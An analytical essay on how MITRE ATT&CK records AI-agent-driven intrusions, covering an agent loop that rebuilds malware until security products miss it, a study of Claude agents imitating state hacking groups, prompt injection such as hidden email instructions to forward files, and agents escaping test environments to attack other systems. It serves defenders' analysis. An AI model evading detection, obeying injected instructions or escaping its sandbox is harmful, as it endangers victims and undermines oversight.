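1. Agents checked whether any security product had begun to detect the malware.
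2. If one had, they changed the program and rebuilt it.
3. They repeated this until nothing detected it.
4. The new version went onto disposable servers, ready for the next victims.

Anthropic's case study gives no technique IDs, but most of the work is easy to place.

| What the agents did | Closest technique | What the ID leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt malware after detection | Indicator Removal from Tools (T1027.005) | How many versions, and how long each took |
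| Registered addresses for phishing | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (T1583.001) | How many, and how quickly the group replaced them |
| Added the group's own devices to victims' accounts | Device Registration (T1098.005) | That the process was automatic |
| Copied whole mailboxes | Remote Email Collection (T1114.002) | That this happened at eight or more organizations |

The first row is the most informative. ATT&CK already has a sub-technique, T1027.005, for an attacker who learns that a tool has set off an alarm, removes whatever gave it away and uses the new version. It would apply both to a programmer who did this once by hand and to an agent that does it every day.

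Anthropic doesn't say how many versions GTG-20006's agents built, how long a rebuild took or for how many days the loop ran. It concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now evade detections faster than defenders can write them. The case is good evidence that such a loop exists, but we can infer little from it about how much the loop achieved.

### A defender who needs four hours

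ATT&CK has no standard field for the time between two steps, the number of targets under attack at once or the number of versions an attacker has tried. Campaign entries include the dates when analysts first and last saw the activity, but these are far too coarse to show a three-hour break-in. The following example uses invented numbers to show what a defender loses without these fields.

Suppose a company needs four hours after the first alert to shut off a stolen account, because someone has to notice the alert, work out what it means, and find a manager willing to lock out a colleague. That is fast enough to stop an intruder who needs two days to become an administrator, but an hour too slow to stop one who needs three hours. In the second case, the company has to assume that the intruder controls every account on the network, and repairing that takes much more work than resetting one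 password.

The number of targets matters most to firms that protect many customers. Suppose a security provider has four analysts, and each needs four hours per intrusion. If attackers strike one customer at a time, an analyst can start at once. If an agent framework gets into 40 customers on the same morning, the last ones wait 36 hours before an analyst looks at their case. The list of techniques used against each customer may still be short and ordinary.

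For rebuilt malware, the outcome depends on two delays. Let D be the time that security products take to recognize a new version, and R the time the attacker takes to replace a version once they do. The malware in use is then recognizable for a share of the time equal to

R / (D + R)

If D is 20 hours and a programmer needs ten days to write each new version, security products recognize the malware 92 percent of the time. If an agent needs only one hour, they recognize it about 5 percent of the time, even though the products are no worse than before. The mapping has the same single entry, T1027.005, in both cases.

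Speed can also expose an attacker. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, and a person doesn't check hundreds of permissions in a minute. A defender could use the rate of activity to spot an agent, but would have to find that rate in the logs or in the free text of a report.

### What the agencies published

British officials moved from forecasting attacks to reporting them within about two months. In September a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still predicting growth in AI-enabled attacks, and Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in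 cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses at enormous scale.

Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarizes the effects as more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also writes that none of the weaknesses are "new or novel" and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

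Some of the rise may come from better recognition. After Microsoft and others described ARTEX in October, victims knew what to look for, so an intrusion they would have recorded as ordinary in August could be recorded as AI-driven in November. Better recognition probably doesn't explain the whole rise, given how many separate organizations reported incidents.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed on November 30. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX and four similar tools and reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. On December 5 the FBI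 updated its November alert with the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). (Both agencies use "super intelligence" for what other people call AI agents. ARTEX runs on ordinary language models.)

The three American documents express scale in quite different ways.

| | FBI, November 13 | CISA, November 30 | FBI, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK IDs | 33 across six phases | None | None in its technical details |
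| Speed | Under three hours to privileged access in some intrusions | "Greater speed and scale" | Account names created within seconds |
| Targets | 2,250 tenants in one campaign, 67,000 people in another | "Numerous incidents" | "Multiple critical infrastructure sectors" |
| Repetition | Over 500 requests in a search of web directories | "High-volume bursts of activity" | "Rapid modifications of failed requests" |

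Only the first gives numbers that defenders could compare with their own response times, and those numbers come from a few campaigns. Terms like "numerous" and "a marked rise" are too vague to show whether the problem later doubled.

Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes all of them as warnings about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

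CISA and the FBI don't fully agree on whether attackers' behavior has changed. CISA states that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use. Five days later, the FBI listed fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found credentials as common signs of an AI agent. ATT&CK would treat these as features of procedures, which don't have IDs. CISA is right about tactics and techniques, but the FBI's description is more convincing on procedures.

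### The case that the catalogue is good enough

Anthropic argues that the behaviors behind the speed and scale of the most dangerous operations need their own IDs. The official warnings contain most of a good argument against this claim.

The NCSC and CISA both say that attackers who use AI rely on old methods, and the FBI mapped ARTEX using only existing categories. Vehent, a security engineer, points out that the ARTEX campaigns used neither previously unknown flaws nor the most advanced models. Attackers have long relied on the same few techniques, and Verizon's analysis suggests that those who use AI mostly stick to familiar ones.

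Known defenses also still work. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and standard security software stopped ARTEX from moving through at least one network. CISA advises exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates, requiring stronger logins, limiting what each account can do and dividing up the network, all of which would have been sensible in 2016. A login page that isn't on the internet is safe even from an attacker who makes 2,900 attempts per minute.

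On this view, speed is a property of an attacker and doesn't belong in a list of methods. Under MITRE's test for new entries, a faster port scan is not a new technique, and giving it a second ID would make the catalogue longer but no more useful.

Much of this argument holds for ARTEX. ATT&CK covers the individual steps, and a company that uses it to find and close its gaps is preparing for agents as well as people. The argument is weaker on which gaps to close first. The FBI says AI-driven attacks quickly chain several minor misconfigurations into administrative control, so it tells organizations to fix weaknesses on a path to something valuable before working through a list ranked by severity. A set of technique IDs doesn't show such paths, because it doesn't record which step made the next one possible.

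The argument also covers little of what happens once an attacker is inside. The FBI now recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. That advice follows from the three-hour timings and could not have been derived from the 33 IDs, which would have been the same if each intrusion had taken a month.

GTG-20006 is a harder case for the view that known defenses are enough, because its loop was built to defeat one of them. Security products that recognize a particular file lose most of their value if the file changes as soon as they can detect it. Other defenses don't depend on recognizing the file. As with LAMEHUG, products that watch for behavior may catch any version of the malware, and limiting what a stolen login can reach works whatever the malware looks like. Criminals were also disguising malware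 to get past antivirus software long before AI, and the loop makes this easier. ATT&CK gives defenders the right name for the practice but doesn't show them that it now takes less effort.

The missing numbers therefore matter little when a company decides whether to require stronger logins, but a great deal when it decides whether to let software lock people out without a person's approval. An automatic system will sometimes cut off a nurse or a payroll clerk by mistake, and the NCSC's Dave Chismon has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that expects intruders to take two days would be right to keep a person in charge of lockouts, but one that expects them to take three hours probably doesn't have time to do that.

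## An experiment in imitating known hacking groups

Analysts also use lists of techniques to work out who carried out an attack. If an intruder's methods match those of a known group, analysts have reason to suspect that group. Attribution can lead to sanctions or criminal charges. In June 2026, a team led by the Spanish company Alias Robotics published an experiment in which AI agents imitated five state-backed hacking groups. The team concluded that AI undermines this kind of attribution.

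### How a technique profile points to a group

The techniques listed on a group's ATT&CK page form its profile. To identify who was behind a new intrusion, an analyst maps it to ATT&CK techniques, compares them with the profiles and gives the most weight to rare techniques. For example, some malware calculates where to send its traffic using the addresses it gets from the internet's naming system (T1568.003). In 2024, ATT&CK recorded this technique for only one of its 152 groups, APT12, so finding it would be good evidence that APT12 was responsible. Getting someone to open a malicious file (T1204.002) would be much weaker evidence for any one group, because ATT&CK recorded it for 79 of them.

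*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that only 34 percent of the groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other group used, while 73 percent had malware of their own.

Whole profiles are usually quite different. Saha and colleagues compared them with the Jaccard index, which is the number of techniques both groups use divided by the number at least one uses. The index averaged 0.07 across all pairs, and the most similar pair reached 0.55.

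Some of this variety comes from missing data. MITRE (2020) acknowledges that the vast majority of incidents never become public, so a group's profile includes only what someone has reported. For example, APT28 was the only group with a record of Network Denial of Service (T1498), although flooding a network with traffic is a very common kind of attack. When Saha and colleagues added a second catalogue with many more groups, further reports, and the vulnerabilities that groups exploit, 64 percent of groups had nothing unique to them.

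Careful analysts therefore use other evidence too, as MITRE advises. Unit 42 compares infrastructure, malware and victims as well as techniques, and considers how well attackers hide their activity. Trend Micro, whose method is described in TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, assumes that some clues are deliberately misleading and weights evidence by type. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) reports better results from also comparing the sequence and frequency of techniques, which a plain list leaves out.

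### Five groups, one model and two networks

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 agents imitate five hacking groups: two Russian military groups (APT28 and Sandworm), a Russian foreign intelligence group (APT29), a Chinese group (APT41) and North Korea's Lazarus Group. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable group that keeps coming back.) Each agent's instructions drew on its group's ATT&CK page and described the group's goals, habits and typical techniques, with example commands. The tools and general instructions were the same for every group.

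The agents attacked two simulated networks. One was a company with about 20 machines, where an intruder could move around fairly easily. The other was a military exercise with about 15 machines belonging to a hospital and a government agency, with firewalls between parts of the network. A second AI agent defended each network and had 30 minutes to prepare. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. Each of the five groups was tested on both networks against both defenders, for a total of 20 experiments, and the attacker had about five and a half hours in each.

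Afterwards, a model extracted the techniques from the logs, and a person checked its work. The main measure of fidelity was precision, the share of the techniques an agent used that also appear in its group's profile. For APT29, precision was 80 percent (33 of the 41 observed techniques).

| Imitated group | Precision on the company network | Machines taken, Opus 4.6 defending | Machines taken, alias2-mini defending |
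|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 71% (32 of 45) | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 80% (33 of 41) | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 64% (27 of 42) | 4 | 11 |
| Sandworm | 60% (25 of 42) | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus Group | 55% (21 of 38) | 8 | 10 |

The agents rarely got past the outer defenses of the military network. Some used only three or four techniques, mainly scanning and guessing passwords, which were far too few to resemble any particular group.

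### Why 80 percent is not a good likeness

An agent can score well on precision just by using common techniques. One that scans a network, guesses passwords and copies files will match part of almost any well-documented profile, whatever its instructions. The team could have tested whether the instructions made the difference by scoring each agent against the other four profiles, or by running an agent with no group to imitate, but they report neither test. They also didn't ask analysts to guess which group an agent was imitating.

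Balassone and colleagues do name a typical technique for three of the imitated groups, all of which appeared late in the attacks. But their own results show each of these techniques in attacks by agents playing other groups:

| Technique | Presented as typical of | Also used by agents playing |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a stolen password hash (T1550.002) | APT28 | APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus Group |
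| Posing as a server to copy a network's password hashes (T1003.006) | APT29 | Sandworm |
| Intercepting passwords in Linux's login system (T1556.003) | APT41 | APT28 |

An analyst who relied on these three techniques could easily have named the wrong group.

The agents also left out much of what makes the real groups recognizable. None used custom malware or encrypted its control traffic to hide it, and they hardly used phishing because they started with a route into the outer network. The APT29 agent's instructions described operations "measured in months and years, not days", but it had only five and a half hours, and in one run it gave itself away by guessing passwords.

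### A forged signature or no signature

AI agents could make technique profiles less useful for identifying attackers in two ways. If an agent can produce any group's profile on request, an attacker can frame someone else, and a matching profile is evidence only of what the attacker wanted analysts to see. If agents drift towards the same techniques whatever their instructions, analysts can't use the profile to tell attackers apart. Forgery is worse for an analyst, who may accuse the wrong country, while convergence mostly leaves the analyst with less evidence.

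*Synthetic APTs* says in its abstract that the imitations were good enough to be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups", but says in its discussion that the agents' activity bore "little resemblance" to the assigned profiles and was hard to attribute because it was too generic. The results fit the second claim much better. The agents started with much the same scanning and password guessing whichever of the five groups they were imitating. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, the agent also took over Velociraptor, a tool that the defender used to inspect and control computers. None of the five profiles includes that takeover.

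But this convergence may come mainly from the shared setup rather than the model. Every agent on the company network started in the same place with the same tools, and Velociraptor still had its preset password unless the defender changed it. Five human testers might well have taken over Velociraptor too. A comparison with people, or with agents running other models, would help to separate the model's effect from the network's. In a preliminary test, the team used a second set of scaffolding on a different network and got similar precision for APT28 and APT29, but they didn't test the other three groups.

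The experiment does not rule out forgery, because its agents were not trying to fool an analyst. An attacker who wanted to do so could deliberately choose rare techniques and reuse a group's leaked malware. Such forgery predates AI. In 2018, Sandworm planted North Korean and Chinese code in the malware it used against the Winter Olympics. AI probably makes it easier to copy a group's methods. But a forger who works from ATT&CK can copy only what is public, while a security company that has followed a group for years may also know its unpublished malware and servers.

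The experiment only weakly supports the paper's broader conclusion that individuals can now operate like state-backed groups. The agents did well on a network with preset passwords on its security tools, and they didn't have to find victims, develop malware or stay hidden for months.

### What decided whether the attack worked

The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of group. Balassone and colleagues count all ten attacks on the company network as successes and none of the ten on the military network. On the company network, the smaller defender lost an average of 9.8 machines and Opus 4.6 lost 4.6, but every attack succeeded against both.

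Two results don't fit this split neatly. Against Opus 4.6, the agent playing Sandworm took only two machines on the company network, both firewalls. That doesn't seem to meet the team's threshold of three machines or control of the network's accounts. On the military network, one attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

The team credits the division of the military network into separate parts. That is plausible, but the two networks also differed in other ways, including the passwords an intruder could find. Time may also have mattered. In the team's earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 for the military one, so five and a half hours was enough for the company network but not for the military one. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers on the military network had run out of new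 things to try and were repeating the same scans well before the end.

An agent's list of techniques depends a lot on the victim's network. With the same model and instructions, agents used between 16 and 41 techniques on the company network and between 3 and 24 on the military one. An analyst trying to attribute the attacks might take the lists from the two networks for the work of different attackers.

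### Two similar campaigns in Latin America

A similar convergence may already be happening in real attacks. While investigating the attacker behind the Mexican government breach, Trend Micro found a second campaign, against financial organizations in Brazil. Both sets of attackers used AI agents, sent the agents' commands through the same kind of tunnel and used several of the same public hacking tools. Each also developed its own backdoor for relaying traffic.

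Trend Micro listed 27 techniques for the first campaign and 17 for the second, and 11 appear on both lists. That gives a Jaccard index of 0.33, nearly five times the average for pairs of groups in ATT&CK. The comparison is rough, because one company mapped both campaigns at the same time, while ATT&CK's profiles combine reports from many companies over many years.

Trend Micro at first thought the campaigns might be related. It separated them mainly because one set of attackers seemed to speak Spanish and the other Portuguese, judging by their files rather than their techniques. Language is a less reliable clue when AI writes the scripts, since a model can write comments in whichever language the attacker asks for.

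Unit 42 also investigated both clusters of attacks and found similar signs of trial and error. In the Mexican cluster, the attackers ran a series of numbered scripts as they struggled to copy password files. In the Brazilian cluster, they tried nine versions of a tunneling program within two hours, and some of their scripts had names with words like "creative" and "careful". Unit 42 takes these as signs that a language model was writing the code.

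The evidence that unrelated attackers look alike because they use the same models has two gaps. Trend Micro couldn't identify the model used in Brazil, so it may not have been one of those used in Mexico. The attackers may also be related. Unit 42 found that the two clusters had overlapping relay servers, which could mean that they shared a supplier or had a closer connection. Unit 42 still treats them as separate groups that adopted AI independently, and Trend Micro says the true relationship is unknown.

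### Identifying the model

If AI makes attackers harder to tell apart, defenders may still be able to identify which AI they used. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an attacking agent passwords that look valuable. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write short texts, such as an entry in a maintenance log. If the name looks false, software compares the wording of the texts with samples from known models.

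This method identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90 percent of the time on average. Other tests, such as measuring how long an agent waits for a slow reply, identified the right scaffolding out of four candidates in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped to identify the model. The method works only if the agent responds to the bait, and attackers who know about it could have a different model write the texts.

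Knowing the model is much less useful than knowing the group, because thousands of people may use the same model. But if the model runs on a company's servers, investigators could ask that company, which may be able to find the account behind the attack, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. This wouldn't work if the attacker runs an open model on their own computers, because there would be no account to find.

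## MITRE's revisions and the proposals to go further

The AI companies that can trace an attacker's account are also among MITRE's main sources on how attackers use AI. ATT&CK's earliest AI technique, T1588.007, covers only obtaining a model. MITRE created it in March 2024 and last revised it in October 2025, according to Y-Security. Positive Technologies' *T1588.007* reproduces the definition, which compares using a public model to "outsourcing or automating certain tasks". That comparison was fair for an attacker using a chatbot in 2024, but it does not fit GTG-1002.

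### Two techniques for preparing an attack

In October 2025, MITRE said it needed more data on how attackers used AI during intrusions. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 a month later, and version 19 of ATT&CK, released in April 2026, included the campaign. But the two techniques in that release that deal most directly with AI, T1682 and T1683, both cover preparation for an attack.

T1682 covers attackers who ask a public AI service about their targets. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) lists what they might want to know, such as who works at an organization, what technology it uses, which companies it deals with and whether anyone there has secrets that could be used for extortion. MITRE gives two examples. APT42, an Iranian group, used language models to look for official email addresses and to research potential business partners. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them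 to identify think tanks, government organizations and experts to target with phishing emails.

An attacker could do the same research with a search engine, and ATT&CK already had a technique for that (T1593). But ATT&CK sorts much of its Reconnaissance tactic by the source of the information, with separate entries for open websites, closed sources, technical databases and the victim's own website. T1682 adds AI services to those sources, so it is at most a minor exception to MITRE's practice of not adding a technique just because AI performs a familiar one. That makes it a weak precedent for an entry about AI that makes decisions.

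T1683, Generate Content, has two sub-techniques. Written Content (T1683.001) includes phishing lures, fabricated job credentials and the stories that sustain a false persona. Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002) includes fake identity documents and voices that the attacker alters during a live call. Both also cover content that a person made by hand or a contractor supplied, so neither ID shows that the attacker used AI. MITRE notes that AI has let attackers produce synthetic media at scale, but the ID is the same however many fake photographs an attacker produces. MITRE likewise treats AI as one means among several in T1684, the social engineering technique from the same release.

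### What version 20 added

The release notes for version 20, from October 2026, list "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". The AI-focused ones presumably describe attacks on AI, and the AI-enabled ones describe attacks that use it. The Enterprise part grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques between MITRE's April and October figures. Rees, in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, also counts nine additions and shows where most of them are. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, mentions two that fit the remaining places.

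| Addition | Tactic | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Execution | Target |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | Execution | Target, possibly also the attacker's tool |
| Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696) and two sub-techniques | Stealth | Unclear, since the name suggests getting past checks that block automated programs |
| Taking data out through AI agents | Probably Exfiltration | Probably target |
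| Stealing app-specific passwords, which get around multi-factor login | Probably Credential Access | None |
| A new variant of Stage Capabilities (T1608) | Resource Development | Unclear |
| A new variant of Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Defense Impairment | Unclear |

Prompt injection means feeding a language model instructions that its owner would not want it to follow. In ATLAS, MITRE calls it direct when the attacker types the instructions into the model, and indirect when the model takes them in from another source, such as a web page, during normal operation. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions to forward the employee's files.

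These entries bring into ATT&CK some of what an analyst previously had to look up in ATLAS. In version 20, the GTG-1002 entry still has no row for the attackers' deception of Claude. T1699 would cover that deception if MITRE defined it as broadly as ATLAS defines direct injection, which includes getting a model to produce harmful content. But MITRE filed T1699 under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code, which suggests that it had in mind AI systems inside the victim's network, and Claude wasn't one of those.

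None of the nine additions appears to record orchestration or autonomy. Prompt injection is an attack on a model. Staging capabilities means putting malware or other material where the attack will need it, and disabling tools means switching off security software, so a variant of either can't show who planned the attack. An attacker whose agent fills in web forms may have to get past bot checks, but so may an attacker using a simple script. The technique for taking data out through AI agents comes closest. Even if it covers the attacker's agents as well as the victim's, its ID would show that an agent carried the data, but not whether the agent decided what to take.

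Anthropic mapped its 832 accounts to version 18, two releases earlier. Its complaint that orchestration and autonomous decisions have no ID still seems correct.

### Techniques that the victim can't see

MITRE publishes detection advice for each technique, but it has almost none for T1682. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) explains that "much of this takes place outside the visibility of the target organization" and suggests watching for later stages of the attack, such as the attempt to get in. MITRE's *Detection of Generate Content* (2026) repeats this advice word for word for T1683.

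Suppose Kimsuky asks a model for experts on Korean security policy and then sends one of them an email that mentions a recent article. The expert's employer can find the email and map it as phishing. The email doesn't show whether Kimsuky found the expert with a model or a search engine, so a careful analyst would leave out T1682. The company that runs the model can see the question and would include T1682. Both mappings would be correct, but someone who compared them might conclude that they described different attacks.

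This affects any attempt to measure AI use by counting IDs. If the number of T1682 entries doubles next year, attackers may be asking models more questions, or AI companies may be publishing more reports. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers would not be counted, because no outsider would see their questions and MITRE's definition covers only publicly accessible services.

ATT&CK has always included some actions that victims can't see, such as writing malware or registering a web address. Listing them helps analysts describe an attacker fully. But a security team that uses ATT&CK to find gaps in its monitoring can do nothing about T1682, so its coverage map will always show a gap there.

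Prompt injection is easier to observe because a company that runs an AI assistant can log what the assistant reads and does, as it does for its servers. Victims should therefore find it easier to report the attacks on AI in version 20 than the uses of AI in version 19.

### Anthropic's proposal

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic want MITRE to add "new cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for behavior that links several techniques, which a category for any single technique would miss. They name three kinds of agent behavior: orchestrating an attack from start to finish, deciding during the attack where to go next, and selecting targets. They report that Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could change. In February, MITRE (2026) set up an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK's long-term integrity, and the council might also take an interest.

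Anthropic hasn't published definitions for the categories or rules for applying them. It is building its own detection signals for some of the same behavior, including autonomous work over many steps, an AI's choice of where to move next, and the use of tools through MCP servers. So it evidently expects to recognize this behavior in its own data, but it is less clear whether anyone else could.

A short invented sequence makes the proposal easier to test. An attacker's agent is already inside a company's network and has a stolen password.

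1. At 02:10 the agent lists the servers it can reach (T1018).
2. At 02:11 it tries to open the shared folders on a file server, and a firewall blocks it (T1021.002).
3. At 02:13 it picks a backup server instead and logs in through SSH (T1021.004).
4. At 02:40, after a person approves, it copies the backups out over the channel that carries its commands (T1041).

Under Anthropic's proposal, an analyst would keep the four IDs and add a label for the decision at 02:13. The other two labels are harder to apply. The agent ran most of the sequence, but a person approved the theft, and Anthropic doesn't say how much human approval an orchestrated attack can include. The agent chose the backup server but not the company. In Monterrey, Claude likewise chose the industrial gateway but apparently not the water utility. "Target selection" could mean either choice, but an agent that picks a server within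 an assigned company is still carrying out someone else's decision about whom to attack.

### What would justify the label

The evidence for any of these labels could come from three places.

| Evidence | Who is likely to have it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between the attacker and the model | The AI company, or anyone who finds them exposed | Who first proposed a step and who approved it |
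| The code of the attacker's framework | Investigators who find a copy | Which decisions the framework left to the model |
| Logs from the victim's network | The victim and its security company | Order, speed and failed attempts |

The victim in the example would see a blocked connection, then a login to the backup server two minutes later. An AI agent could leave exactly the same logs as a script with the instruction "if one server fails, try the next". The two would differ in why they chose the backup server. The agent may have worked out that backups contain copies of everything, while the script may have reached the second name on a list.

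The label also cannot be based on the absence of a person, because computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s and analysts have described them without a category for autonomy. AI adds judgment about an unfamiliar network, which is much harder to observe than automation.

A looser rule, applying the label whenever the attacker used an agentic tool, would be easy to check but nearly useless, because most of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues also found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. The label would have to depend on what the agent decided, and checking that requires access to the conversations or the framework's code.

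Even GTG-1002 would be disputed, because Anthropic's report is unclear about how much of the coordination Claude did. MITRE's curators would have had to settle that without seeing the conversations. The Mexican breach would be easier to settle, since three companies examined files from it.

If MITRE adopted the categories, it would depend heavily on AI companies to fill them in. Those companies have reasons to make their models look both capable and safe. MITRE already relies on security companies that sell products against the threats they report, so a conflict of interest wouldn't rule AI companies out as sources. But several security companies can often examine the same malware, while usually only one company has the attacker's conversations with a model.

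### Something the attacker does, or something about the attacker

The decision at 02:13 does badly on MITRE's test for new techniques. It resembles a behavior more than skill or motive does, because it happens at a specific time. But a decision by itself changes nothing on the network, and the defender would block the SSH login the same way whoever chose it.

Orchestration is even less like a technique, because it describes how the attacker has organized the work and stays the same through all four steps. ATT&CK's software entries can already record part of it. An entry for a framework like ARTEX could list what the framework does, and a campaign entry could link to it. That would show which system was available to the attacker, but not how much freedom the attacker gave it.

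A better argument for recording autonomy somewhere is that defenders can use the information. Some defenses work on agents but not on people, such as the decoys that Pasquini and colleagues used to get agents to reveal which model they were using. A company that knows it is facing an agent also has more reason to let software lock accounts without waiting for a manager. However, telling defenders that an agent was making the decisions doesn't require a new technique.

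The label might also stop separating dangerous attackers from ordinary ones. Guru and colleagues expect the techniques that distinguish high-risk attackers today to become the baseline, so defenders will need another way to rank attackers. The same could happen to orchestration. By September 2026, Anthropic was already reporting GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Once most new campaigns carry the label, it will be more useful for studying the history of attacks than for deciding which alerts to handle first.

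### Other remedies for the same four steps

MITRE could record more about AI-run attacks without adding categories to the matrix. The options differ in how much of the sequence they preserve.

| Remedy | What it would record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK as it is | Four IDs, with details in free text | Any searchable record of the failure, the times or the agent's choice |
| Anthropic's categories | The four IDs and a label for the agent's decision | The times and the failure |
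| Richer procedure records | For each step, who chose it, when it happened and whether it worked | How one step led to another |
| Attack Flow | The order, the times and the blocked attempt that led to the SSH login | Who made the choice, except in free text |
| Fields on the campaign entry | AI ran the steps, a person approved the theft, 30 minutes, one target | The choice of the backup server |
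| A separate risk score | One number | All four steps |

**Richer procedure records** would add a few fixed fields to the free text that MITRE already writes for each row of a campaign entry. These could record, for example, whether the step succeeded and whether it was chosen by a person, an AI, or an AI with a person's approval. In the example, MITRE would mark the second step "failed" and the third "AI". Readers could then search for every lateral movement that an AI chose, which they can't do now.

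These fields would be hard to fill in. For GTG-1002, MITRE could take the three kinds of human approval from Anthropic's report but would have to enter "unknown" in many other rows. Analysts would also disagree. Ryan and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement on techniques that have written definitions, and "who chose this step" is a vaguer question. When GPT-4.1 proposed a task in the Mexican breach and the attacker passed it to Claude, one analyst might credit the person and another the model. Analysts would agree more often on a field with three or four coarse values than on a scale from 0 to 10.

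It would also need a note on the evidence. MITRE has done something similar in ATLAS by adding each technique's maturity grade as a field in the downloadable data file, so that software can filter by it. A grade for autonomy could separate claims based on conversations from guesses based on speed.

**Attack Flow**, published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is a format for describing attacks as sequences. An analyst draws each action as a box, gives it a technique ID and connects it to whatever the action made possible. Actions can have start and end times, and a condition can lead to one action if it is true and another if it is false. In the example, a condition would follow the second step, and the SSH login would be on the branch for a blocked connection.

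This is the only remedy on the list that shows how steps depend on one another, so it is the best one for describing the paths of small misconfigurations that the FBI wants organizations to close. A defender could see that closing SSH on the backup server would have blocked this path. But a flow takes much longer to draw than a list of IDs takes to write. Claude ran thousands of commands in the Mexican breach, and a diagram with a box for each would be unreadable. An analyst would have to merge commands into larger steps, and might lose the choices that showed what the agent decided.

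**Fields on campaign entries** would be the easiest change. They would work better for recording speed and scale than autonomy, because an operation has a fastest break-in and a number of targets but rarely a single level of human control. MITRE could record the shortest time from entry to administrator privileges, how many organizations the attacker tried to enter, and how many it did enter. The last two would need separate fields because they are easy to confuse, as the FBI's two accounts of the ConnectWise attacks showed.

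The same fields would work less well on group entries, which combine operations from many years. For example, APT42 used language models for research on some occasions, but a "uses AI" mark on its group page would also affect how readers see operations it ran before such models existed.

**A separate risk score** such as ARiES would help an investigator decide which case to open first, even without a good estimate of the attacker's skill. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the top six attackers stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). But the score relies on Anthropic's classifiers and its access to the attacker's requests. MITRE's curators have neither, and a victim couldn't recalculate the score to check it. The score makes more sense as something an AI company publishes alongside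 a mapping than as part of ATT&CK.

A coarse field on each procedure looks like the best of these ways to record who made the decisions. It puts the information next to the step it concerns, so the record of one operation can include both a choice by an AI and an approval by a person, and it doesn't change the list of techniques. Campaign fields would add the speed and number of targets with little extra work. Attack Flow is worth the additional effort in the few cases where investigators have good records.

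### Intrusions that nobody aimed at the victim

All of these remedies assume that some person or group is behind the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, without anyone directing them at those victims. It is unclear whom a group entry would name in such cases.

The company that ran the test didn't choose the victim, and calling the company a threat group would list it alongside APT28. The model isn't a group in ATT&CK's sense either. MITRE could describe the agent in a software entry, but readers would expect an attacker to have used the software. The closest fit would be a campaign entry with no group attached, which MITRE already writes for unidentified attackers, though it would have to drop its usual phrase "the adversary used".
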